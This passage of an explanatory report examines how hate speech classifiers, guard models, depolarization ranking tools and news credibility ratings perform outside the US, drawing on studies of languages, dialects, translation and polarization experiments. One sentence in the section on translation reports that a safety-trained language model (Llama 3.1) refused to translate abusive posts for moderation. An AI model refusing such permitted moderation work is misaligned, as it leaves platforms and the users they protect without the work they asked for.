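Sabadin and colleagues tried their procedure on sentences from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, some harmless but resembling hate speech, others hateful but without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The five systems were the word list, a conventional toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and a small and a large version of another guard model, Qwen3Guard. The table shows three of the eleven languages, with Hindi written in Latin letters.

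| | English: false positives | English: misses | Arabic: false positives | Arabic: misses | Hindi: false positives | Hindi: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% | 57% | 40% |

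False positives would be much rarer among ordinary comments, few of which look so much like hate speech.

Both error rates depend on the threshold, so the researchers also calculated each system's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compared these AUCs with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences, averaged over hateful and harmless ones.

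In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. The French speakers called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so their standard was easier to match.

Larger models did much better in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large one and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences were readable. PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both languages, so a vendor's claim to support a language is weak evidence that its system works in that language. The conventional classifier reached 0.64 in Hindi, better than any of the guard models, which suggests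 that Latin script doesn't rule out better results.

The large Qwen3Guard's miss rate for hate was 69 percentage points higher in Hindi than in English, whereas chance would produce a gap of about 24 points in the shuffling test. Its false positive rates differed by 11 points between the best- and worst-served languages, about what chance would produce. The test also weakens one of the study's main claims, that PolyGuard both flags harmless sentences most often in Arabic and protects Arabic speakers unusually badly. PolyGuard's miss rates differ between languages by more than chance would produce, but its false positive rates do not, so Arabic's last place for false positives may be due to chance.

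The test has other limits. The researchers used guard models like these to find hate speech, but the models are meant to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy. The test sentences are artificial, and some may have been in the models' training data, because HateCheck has been public since 2021. The English set includes reclaimed slurs that the other sets lack, so its false positive rates are harder to compare with theirs. None of the eleven languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa or counts as low-resource, so gaps may well be larger in languages the test left out.

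The results also don't establish that looking for behaviour would work better than looking for words. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built the test sets for that comparison. A guard model that scores near chance in Arabic may process Arabic poorly, in which case telling it to look for behaviour would not help much.

### African American English and the limits of more data

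Classifiers make similar mistakes in English, which has more data than any other language, so too little data can't be the whole explanation. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all the classifiers rated the dialect as more abusive than standard American English. Sabadin and colleagues cite both findings.

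A higher flagging rate alone doesn't prove bias, since one set of tweets might contain more abuse. Sap and colleagues found more convincing evidence in an experiment in which labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The words had not changed, so at least part of the problem came from how people read them, and more labels from the same people would not have corrected that.

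The same labellers can cause both kinds of error. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would be more likely to flag harmless posts by Black users and to miss abuse aimed at them.

The evidence shows that a large amount of data in a language does not guarantee fair treatment of everyone who speaks it. Data still matters. African American English may itself be scarce in training data, however much standard English there is, and more examples labelled by its speakers would probably help. Validators therefore need to test dialects separately. A good score on American English is weak evidence of how a system will handle a Kenyan comment that the governor "ate" the hospital money, and a good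 score on Arabic may hide errors in the Palestinian dialect.

### Translating into English first

A platform with a good English classifier can translate posts into English and classify the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine translation conference WMT, found that this often works. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier did better than the best off-the-shelf classifier that read the original text. Compared with classifiers trained on the same kind of posts as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

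The 13 wins may overstate translation's advantage, because the researchers picked the best combination for each method by its test score and had more translation combinations to choose from. When they used the same classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages. It helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good machine translation. Translating everything could therefore improve average accuracy while widening the gap between languages.

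Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for hateful memes. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, they collected memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish and gave them to models that read both images and text, with either the original or a translated caption. All the models did worse with translated captions. In one Arabic meme, someone complains during a lovers' quarrel, "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take this as harmless exaggeration, but the literal English translation led to a false positive for misogyny.

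Native speakers rated a sample of the Arabic-to-English translations 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning. A translator can score well on average and still fail on the idioms and insults that matter most for moderation. If a translator rendered "tugeges" as "retarded Kikuyu", as Meta's slur list did, it would turn a joke about party loyalists into an ethnic insult before the text reached the classifier.

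Both results can hold because they compare translation with different alternatives. Many of the off-the-shelf classifiers in the text study were poorly suited to the language or the kind of post, so an English classifier could do better even with a rough translation. The models in the meme study could already process much of the original, so translation offered less benefit and a greater risk of losing useful information. Translation also rarely beat locally trained classifiers, which fits this explanation.

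Memes pose another difficulty because they can have words inside the image. Wang and colleagues translated only the captions, so a model might have had to combine an English caption with Arabic text in the picture. Their result is good evidence against translating captions alone, but weaker evidence about translating everything in a meme. In their survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) accept that translation can be a good strategy but warn that it may lose social and cultural context.

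A validator can find out which method works better on her own platform by running both on the same local cases. She should record refusals as well as errors, because a language model with safety training may refuse to translate abuse, and the worst posts might then never reach the classifier. Bell and colleagues found such refusals with Llama 3.1, and further training on translation reduced them in every language.

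### Whether stronger models are closing the gap

The gap between languages in general skills is narrowing as models get stronger, but tests of hate speech detection do not yet show the same improvement. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared models in English and 14 African languages on seven tasks, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages, a gap of 37 points. The gap was 27 points for Gemma 3, a newer model of the same size, and 14 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

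None of those tasks was moderation, and the gap varied widely between them. GPT-4.1 was three points worse in African languages at recognising what a user wanted, but 21 points worse at judging whether one statement followed from another. Detecting an implied insult is probably more like the second task, because the reader has to work out what the writer left unsaid.

More direct evidence comes from Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models classify posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original Urdu and then in each model's own English translation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their label for 16% to 18% of posts, and two small open models changed theirs for 27% and 32%. The share of posts that a model flagged in English but labelled normal in Urdu ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to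 9.9% for the small Qwen model.

The larger models were clearly more consistent. But these percentages are shares of all posts, harmful or not, and leave out any harmful post that a model passed in both languages, so they are not ordinary miss rates. All five models passed 1,216 posts as normal in their original form, though human labellers had called them hateful. The researchers have not reviewed those posts, so some of the labels may be wrong, but there are enough of them that the models may be missing far more hate than the small percentages suggest.

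The same caution applies to their results on code-mixing, which means using two languages in one message. Labels changed least for Urdu in Latin letters and for Urdu mixed with English, but a model that passed every post as normal would also be perfectly consistent. These results therefore don't show that the models did better than the guard models, which did poorly on Hindi in Latin letters. They also come from only one dataset of each kind, and the mixed one was made for detecting emotions. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found no hate speech dataset that mixes English with Urdu in its own script, so nobody can yet say how well any model handles such posts.

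Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that performance on real tweets was particularly poor in the non-European languages (Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish). Perspective was the best conventional classifier in all three, but its average precision was 8% in Arabic and Indonesian and 2% in Turkish, compared with 31% in French. By country, its average precision was 28% in India, 10% in Kenya and 5% in Nigeria. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, so it has no comparable score.

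Human review takes more moderators when the ranking is poor. In the researchers' simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, while a similar result in Arabic took at least ten times as many. Part of that difference comes from the number of tweets in each language. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, the simulation left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese almost unmoderated.

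The results so far support using a stronger model where one is available, because it will probably make fewer mistakes in most languages. But the worst-served languages may not catch up. In the guard model test, the gaps between languages were wider among the larger models, although even those were small compared with leading general-purpose models. Newer general-purpose models may do better in Swahili, Hausa or Hindi in Latin letters. A platform that plans to use one can check with 200 harmful and 200 harmless local cases in each language, few enough for a small team of native speakers to write and label.

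## Testing depolarization tools in another society

A depolarization tool is meant to change how people feel about each other, so testing whether it works takes an experiment with its users, not just the few hundred labelled sentences that can show whether a classifier recognises hate speech. Before the experiment, somebody has to decide which groups are divided and how to measure the division. About half of the research that could guide those decisions concerns one country.

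### Which groups are divided

*Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) found 2,341 academic papers with "political polarization" in the title or abstract. Of the 1,309 that named a country, 650 (49.7%) named the United States. The real share is probably higher, since many papers about the US don't name a country.

Researchers in the United States can ask people which of two parties they prefer and how they feel about supporters of the other. These questions work less well where parties are short-lived or are not the main division. Kenyan parties often represent shifting alliances between ethnic leaders. Rigathi Gachagua was on the ticket that defeated Raila Odinga in 2022, but later endorsed Odinga for the African Union post. A Kikuyu voter could have warmed to Odinga's party during that time without feeling any differently about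 her Luo neighbours.

In India, much of the hostility online concerns religion, as HateDay's Indian sample showed. Caste also divides people who vote for the same party. A tool could make supporters of the two largest parties friendlier to each other without changing how Hindus feel about Muslims.

India also has many parties, so even in a survey about parties, researchers have to decide which one counts as the other side. Suppose a voter rates her own party at 80 out of 100, its coalition partner at 70 and a rival at 20. The gap is 10 points if researchers compare her party with the partner, 60 if they compare it with the rival, and 35 if they average the two.

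Under an authoritarian government, the main division may be between the regime's supporters and its opponents. Falkenberg and colleagues point out that opposition is hard to measure there, and respondents may be afraid to say which side they are on. Reducing hostility between the two sides could also mean showing people less criticism of the government.

In a comparison of 53 countries that Falkenberg and colleagues cite, affective polarization was high in Kenya, Hungary and Türkiye, low in Japan and the Philippines, and in the middle in the US, so the US is not an extreme that other countries might be approaching. They also report that ethnic and religious differences do not by themselves predict damaging polarization, so a validator cannot just take the groups from a census. She has to find out which divisions politicians exploit and which lead to threats or violence. She can start by asking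 the people she consulted about the moderation standard.

### Whether a score means the same thing in two societies

A ranking of 53 countries depends on the assumption that people everywhere use the survey's scale in the same way. On a "feeling thermometer", respondents rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Researchers usually measure affective polarization as a respondent's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party.

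Checking for measurement equivalence takes several questions about the same attitude, such as the thermometer, comfort with having friends in the group, and trust in its members. Each answer is then modelled as:

answer = intercept + loading × real warmth + error

The loading is the number of points an answer rises when real warmth rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose warmth is zero. Equivalence has three steps, and each one builds on the last:

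1. Same structure: the same questions measure the same attitude in both societies. In a town where people marry and trade across ethnic lines but vote in blocs, the thermometer and the question about friends may have little to do with each other.
2. Same loadings: an equal change in real warmth moves each answer by an equal number of points.
3. Same intercepts: people with the same real warmth give the same answers on average.

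Researchers fit the model to both samples with separate loadings and intercepts, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too. If either constraint makes the fit clearly worse, equivalence fails at that step.

In the hypothetical example below, people in both countries have the same real warmth, on a scale from 0 to 10. In country A, the thermometer rating is 10 times real warmth. In country B, people consider low numbers rude, so the rating is 30 plus 7 times real warmth.

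| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Real warmth towards own group | 8 | 8 |
| Real warmth towards other group | 2 | 2 |
| Rating of own group | 80 | 86 |
| Rating of other group | 20 | 44 |
| Gap | 60 | 42 |

A researcher would wrongly conclude that country A is much more polarized. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the difference in intercepts, but not the difference in loadings. If people adjust only one of the ratings, it doesn't remove the difference in intercepts either. If respondents in country A rated the other ethnic group 15 points higher because the interviewer belonged to it, the gap would shrink to 45 even though nobody's feelings had changed.

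An experiment within one society is less vulnerable to this problem, because people with and without the tool use the thermometer in the same way. Comparing the tool's effect between countries still requires equal loadings. A tool that raised real warmth towards the other group by 0.15 would narrow the measured gap by 1.5 points in country A but only about 1 point in country B. Loadings can also differ within Kenya, between Kikuyu and Luo respondents or between interviews in Swahili and English.

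### Recognising polarized posts in 22 languages

Many depolarization tools use a classifier to choose which posts to move or replace, so the classifier has to recognise the local kind of hostility. For *POLAR*, Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2025) collected about 110,000 texts in 22 languages. Labellers decided whether each text was polarized and, if so, over what, choosing one or more types. The table gives the three types most relevant here for five of the languages.

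| | Polarized texts | Political | Ethnic or racial | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,767 | 98% | 24% | 10% |
| Amharic | 3,747 | 89% | 35% | 3% |
| Hindi | 3,510 | 87% | 14% | 69% |
| Hausa | 587 | 45% | 29% | 24% |
| Swahili | 5,257 | 5% | 71% | 7% |

Only 41 of the polarized English texts were not political. A developer using only the English texts would have almost no examples of ethnic hostility unconnected to party politics, which seems to be the usual kind in the Swahili texts.

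Like other keyword samples, this one does not show how common each kind of polarization is. The researchers also used language models to find more polarized texts in some languages, and took others from existing collections of hate speech. The polarization in the Swahili texts may be mostly ethnic because of the search terms. Likewise, 91% of the Khmer texts and 11% of the Hausa texts were polarized, but these figures are weak evidence of how polarized Cambodia and northern Nigeria are.

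POLAR defines polarization as opinions, beliefs or behaviour becoming more extreme, leading to more division and conflict between groups. A single post cannot show that change, so labellers had to judge whether the post itself was divisive. In one text, the speaker mentions getting a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to queue at the hospital. All three labellers called it polarized because it alludes to privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy. They disagreed about a text in which the speaker asked whether new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote.

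Agreement between labellers, beyond chance, ranged from 0.10 in German to 0.83 in Khmer, with Burmese at 0.13, English at 0.39 and Swahili at 0.56. Naseem and colleagues wrote the guidelines in English, then translated and adapted them, and they note that some terms may have no direct equivalent in other languages. Missing equivalents may explain some of the disagreement, but German has words for all these ideas, so German labellers probably differed over what counts as divisive.

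*SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 67 teams built classifiers from these texts. Systems were scored by macro F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found, averages the results for polarized and other texts, and has a maximum of 1. The best systems scored above 0.8 in most languages, including 0.825 in English and 0.811 in Swahili. They scored lower in Italian (0.730), German (0.761) and Khmer (0.774), so plenty of digital text did not guarantee a good result. The best Burmese system scored 0.891, one of the highest results, although the organisers also call Burmese a weak language.

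Inconsistent labels may explain the German result as much as weak classifiers do. In Khmer, the labellers agreed, but the classifiers had few examples of texts that were not polarized. The Burmese score is odd given how little the labellers agreed, but the classifiers may have learned to recognise topics or phrases peculiar to the existing hate speech collection the texts came from.

Identifying the type of polarization was harder. The best score was 0.569 in Swahili and 0.532 in English. On average, the systems recognised 90.5% of the religious cases in Hindi but only 36.5% in Telugu, another Indian language. Religious cases made up 69% of the polarized Hindi texts and 17% of the Telugu ones, so a shortage of training examples is a likely reason for the gap. A tool meant to calm religious hostility in Telugu would miss most cases of it if it performed like the average system.

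### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Even a tool that picks the right posts may not change anyone's attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this in the United States during the 2024 presidential campaign and the months after it. Their sample was 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

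- raise posts and comments with "bridging" qualities
- raise bridging posts and comments, and lower toxic ones
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replace political posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value
- add news from 95 outlets that ratings companies consider reliable

The first two algorithms used experimental scores from Jigsaw's Perspective. Jigsaw, which partly funded the study, had trained a language model on people's ratings of 11,973 comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, The New York Times and other forums. The model scored comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The first algorithm ranked posts by the average of these scores. The second took the same average and subtracted the average of a set of negative scores, including those for insults, attacks on identity and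 moral outrage.

Suppose a Kenyan woman writes an angry post about her father's death in a hospital that had no drugs. Her post scores 0.6 for the positive qualities and 0.5 for the negative ones, while a bland post about the same hospital scores 0.4 and 0.1. The first algorithm ranks her post higher, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the second subtracts the negative score from the positive one and ranks the bland post higher, by 0.3 to 0.1.

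The team dropped a score for nuance because it mostly measured comment length. Perspective is closing, so anyone who wants to copy these algorithms has to find or build replacements for its scores, and could train them on local people's ratings.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores in the ordinary-ranking group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person with one of the new rankings would be less polarized than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the algorithms had no effect. The gap between the parties' thermometer ratings shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the US over the past four decades. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

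Raising bridging posts and lowering toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. Raising bridging posts alone had no significant effect, but the data were insufficient to show that it worked less well than also lowering toxic posts.

The reduction is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The pooled result passed the usual 5% test for significance, but the researchers examined ten main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would pass by chance. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar drop of 2.1 points. But large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarization from showing posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts or showing less from like-minded sources.

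The experiment found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 more minutes a day on X, so adopting such a ranking would not necessarily lose a platform much business.

A Kenyan or Indian platform cannot assume that it would get the same result. The participants were American, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all did a good part of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. The two algorithms that replaced political posts were built around American parties. One relied on a language model's estimate of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, and the team had not systematically checked those estimates. The instructions for the other gave the example of Texas producing more solar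 energy than California. Somebody would have to write new instructions about, say, Hindus and Muslims, and decide which stereotypes to challenge.

The experiment also changed only the feeds of scattered individuals, while the behavior of their friends and the politicians they followed did not change. Felton (2026) argues that trials of quitting social media have the same limitation, because a teenager who quits still lives among peers who use it. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people would share calmer posts and politicians would have a reason to write them. That is plausible, but politicians could also learn to express contempt in compassionate language or move their attacks to private groups. The experiment cannot show which would happen.

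### When leaving Facebook had different effects

Experiments in which people stop using a platform provide more evidence from outside the US. In 2018, researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users to study the effects of leaving social media for the month before the midterm elections, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Leaving reduced political polarization. Falkenberg and colleagues write that both disagreement over policy and dislike of the other side fell, but Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, report that the fall in dislike was not statistically significant.

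Asimovic and colleagues expected a similar result in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They randomly divided 556 Facebook users and asked one group to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. The people who left Facebook ended the week with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed.

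The researchers' explanation is that Facebook gives some people their only regular contact with other ethnic groups. The effect was concentrated among participants who lived in places where nearly everyone belonged to one ethnic group. Someone there who leaves Facebook loses contact with individual Serbs or Bosniaks but still hears what politicians say about them. Someone in a mixed town still meets them at work or in shops.

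The explanation is reasonable but not well established, because the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in Cyprus, which found no overall effect. The pattern with offline contact reappeared, but only among participants studied in 2021.

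Studies in other countries also found effects on polarization near zero. In France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found that deactivating Facebook had essentially no effect on feelings about parties, ideological groups or citizens with a Maghrebi or African background. In Brazil, people who cut back on WhatsApp recalled fewer false rumours, but their polarization did not change significantly, according to *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

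The two studies differ too much to show that social media divides Americans and unites Bosnians. The American study measured attitudes toward parties over a month, while the Bosnian one measured attitudes toward ethnic groups over a week at an especially painful time of year. Leaving Facebook removes family news and friendly contact along with the hostility, whereas a ranking tool only changes the mix of posts. The Bosnian result is still a good reason to test a tool separately on people with little offline contact with the other group. A tool that ranks every post mentioning ethnicity lower may hide the friendly ones too.

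A much larger study could soon clarify how much such effects vary. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) planned to have people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, and to measure their attitudes to other groups, exposure to hostility, well-being and knowledge of the news. They scheduled data collection throughout 2026 and had not published results by early December. They expect more than 8,000 participants, or about 350 per country. At that size, a simple comparison within one country could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, roughly ten times the effect of the new rankings in the US. The study will therefore be better for comparing types of country, such as richer and poorer ones, than for measuring the effect in any single country.

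### AI-supported dialogue

Besides rearranging feeds, software can help opposing groups find statements they both accept. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, did this from April to July 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first met separately online, then all three groups met together.

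Participants wrote anonymous answers to questions and voted on a selection of other people's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest, then ranked the answers partly by their lowest support in any group. By that measure, an answer accepted by 72% of one group and 70% of another ranks above one accepted by 95% and 55%, even though the second has higher average support. A language model turned the top answers into clearer statements while trying to keep people's own words. Human experts reviewed these statements, and the participants voted again. At least 84% of each side supported every statement in the final set, which included joint demands to world leaders.

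The project is good evidence that the method can find common ground during a war among people who want to find it. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to talk to the other side. The project also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the dialogue changed anyone's attitude. Konya and colleagues call it a case study and not research.

The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. In Libya, a UN mission used them during ceasefire negotiations. Diplomats clearly find the method useful, but before offering it to ordinary users in Kenya or India, a validator would still need to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

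### Calm and justified grievance

People who have suffered an injustice have reason to be angry, and a tool that ranks angry posts lower makes them harder to hear. The second algorithm would move readers from the post by the woman whose father died in the hospital to the bland one, which would benefit the governor. Warmer feelings toward the other side are also not obviously an improvement if that side is an army that burned down your village.

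Stray and colleagues reply that they want to change conflict "from destructive to constructive forms", not remove it or force people to agree, so they measured hostility, empathy and support for violence instead of agreement on policy. On this view, the woman can still accuse the governor, and more of his supporters may listen if the feed around her post contains fewer insults.

The reply answers the charge that depolarization means consensus, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm treats grievances fairly, because none of the experiment's main outcomes measured whose posts lost readers. An algorithm could reduce hostility by helping people argue constructively or by hiding a minority's complaints, and thermometer scores might improve equally in either case.

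Dialogue projects face a similar difficulty in choosing their words. Konya and colleagues deliberately avoided the term "occupation" when describing their project, while acknowledging its legal importance and its place in many participants' lives. They wanted any political position to come from the participants, not from the researchers. That is a reasonable aim for a mediator, but a Palestinian reader could object that leaving out the word is also a political choice.

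A validator can test whether a depolarization tool suppresses grievances. She can take posts that report abuse by officials or by a dominant group, have local people confirm that the posts contain no incitement, and compare how many users see them with and without the tool. If the tool reduces readership of these posts much more than readership of other political posts, it is suppressing grievances, regardless of how warmly survey respondents feel toward other groups.

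### Designing a local pilot

Suppose a platform wants to try a bridging algorithm in Kenya well before an election. The validator should choose one main outcome in advance, together with the people she consulted about the standard. Willingness to have neighbours or colleagues from another ethnic group is closer to what matters than feelings about parties, which would be a poor choice because party alliances change. She can also measure reports of ethnic threats and the readership of posts about official abuse. She should test the survey questions in each language and check that they measure the same attitude across ethnic groups.

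The experiment should have at least three groups of users. One keeps the ordinary ranking, one gets the imported algorithm, and one gets a version with classifiers trained on Kenyan ratings. The third group makes the experiment more expensive, but it is the only direct way to test whether local training improves the effect. All three should use the same software with the same delay, as in the American experiment, so that differences in feed speed do not distort the comparison.

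The number of participants depends on how small an effect the validator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, she needs about 17,400 people in each group. If she also surveys everyone beforehand, and the answers to the two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, she needs about 8,900 per group. Few outside researchers can afford this. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and only 3,739 people completed the last survey. A platform can reach this many people much more easily because it controls their feeds.

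Assigning whole communities, such as towns or large Facebook groups, to each ranking would capture some of the effects people have on each other. It also takes more participants, since members of a community resemble one another. With 50 people per community and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.02), the sample has to be about twice as large.

The validator should also name a few subgroups in advance and recruit enough people from each. The Bosnian experiment suggests separating people in mixed areas from those who live almost entirely among their own group. She should also look at women and small ethnic minorities. Suppose the tool improves attitudes by 0.05 standard deviations among the 90% of users who belong to larger groups and worsens them by 0.3 among the other 10%. The average is still an improvement of 0.015, so the pilot would look like a success in a report that gave only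 the average.

Finally, she needs to write a stopping rule before the pilot starts. Suppose 2,000 people have the new ranking and 2,000 the ordinary one, and about 2% of each group, or 40 people, would normally report an ethnic threat in a given month. She could stop the pilot if the group with the new ranking reports at least 20 more threats than the other. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in roughly one or two months out of a hundred, so six monthly checks would carry about an 8% risk of stopping a harmless tool. That risk is acceptable because stopping only means restoring the ordinary ranking while people investigate.

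A panel as independent as the one that set the moderation standard should apply the rule. It also needs the power to stop the pilot without waiting for the monthly figures if violence breaks out or users show that the tool is hiding warnings of violence.

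## Checking credibility and misinformation classifiers

One of the algorithms that reduced polarization in the American experiment added news from outlets that ratings companies consider reliable. A Kenyan platform that wanted to copy it would need someone to judge which Kenyan outlets are reliable. Every credibility classifier depends on such a judgement, because the wording of a claim doesn't show whether it is true. For example, "The county hospital has run out of insulin" reads the same whether or not the hospital has insulin.

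Developers base their standard of truth on ratings of news sites, fact-checkers' verdicts, or what a language model learned in training or finds by searching. All of these sources are less useful outside North America and Western Europe.

### Ratings of news sites

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 and sells the scores to technology companies and researchers. According to its *FAQ*, NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 sources, which account for about 95% of the news people read and share online in nine countries: the US, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. None of these countries is in Africa or South Asia. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) reports that coverage had been stable since 2022, particularly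 for the US, Canada, France, Italy and Germany. According to the researchers' conference slides, roughly 76% of the about 12,000 sites in an earlier version of the database were American.

Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) encountered this gap in *Friends as Sensors*, which used NewsGuard to study about 58 million tweets from English-speaking users. The most widely shared unrated sites included several genuine outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. The researchers left unrated links out of their analysis of news quality, which is reasonable in a study of an American election, but a platform has to rank those links. Treating unrated sites as untrustworthy would demote a Kenyan newspaper along with the hoax sites, while treating them as average would rank the hoax sites as high as the newspaper.

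Extending the ratings to more countries would raise the question of what they measure. The table scores two hypothetical outlets using NewsGuard's weights, most of which appear in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024). The first is an accurate magazine run by exiles, who hide their names and backers to protect relatives at home and do not regularly publish corrections. The second is a state broadcaster that avoids outright falsehoods but leaves out the government's abuses.

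| Criterion | Maximum | Exiled magazine | State broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Regularly corrects errors | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
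| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 82 |

If the rater also decided that the broadcaster mixed news with opinion, its score would drop to 69.5 and the order would reverse. The ranking therefore depends on a rater who reads the language and knows what the broadcaster left out. NewsGuard contacts sites before publishing criticism and explains each score in writing, so a careful reader could learn why the magazine lost points, but a ranking algorithm uses only the score.

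News sites in the US, too, can be accurate without disclosing who owns them. In Spotlight PA's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report*, 99% of the state's news sites passed the test for not repeatedly publishing false content, but only 57% passed on corrections and 45% on disclosing ownership. An undisclosed owner is therefore a poor indicator of false reporting in Pennsylvania, and an even less reliable one where owners could be arrested if they were named. Small vernacular outlets may also publish mainly through a Facebook page or a radio station, so a rating of websites would miss them.

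Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a free alternative, rates 9,365 sources. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that one man in North Carolina owns it and makes all its final decisions, and that its website describes the method as "not a tested scientific method". They found it in 372 research papers. Eight of the 32 most cited were developing ways to detect misinformation, so a classifier can end up learning the owner's opinions as truth.

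MBFC's political scale runs from left to right, with 35% of the weight on economics, 35% on social values and 15% each on the balance of news reports and on editorials. This works poorly for an outlet that wants extensive state ownership and strict religious tradition. Suppose it scores −7.5 on economics, +7.5 on social values and +5 on each of the other two. The economic and social scores cancel out, leaving a weighted total of 1.5, which MBFC classes as "least biased". That category earns the most points towards MBFC's separate credibility rating, unless MBFC's owner classes the outlet as questionable.

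MBFC's credibility rating also deducts two points from outlets in countries it classifies as having "total oppression", including Myanmar. An independent newspaper there with a high rating for facts (3 points), a slight political lean (2) and medium traffic (1) would have 6 points, enough for "high credibility", but the deduction lowers it to 4, or "medium". The army's broadcaster loses the same two points, so the deduction doesn't distinguish it from the independent newspaper. A popular outlet can offset the full deduction with high traffic.

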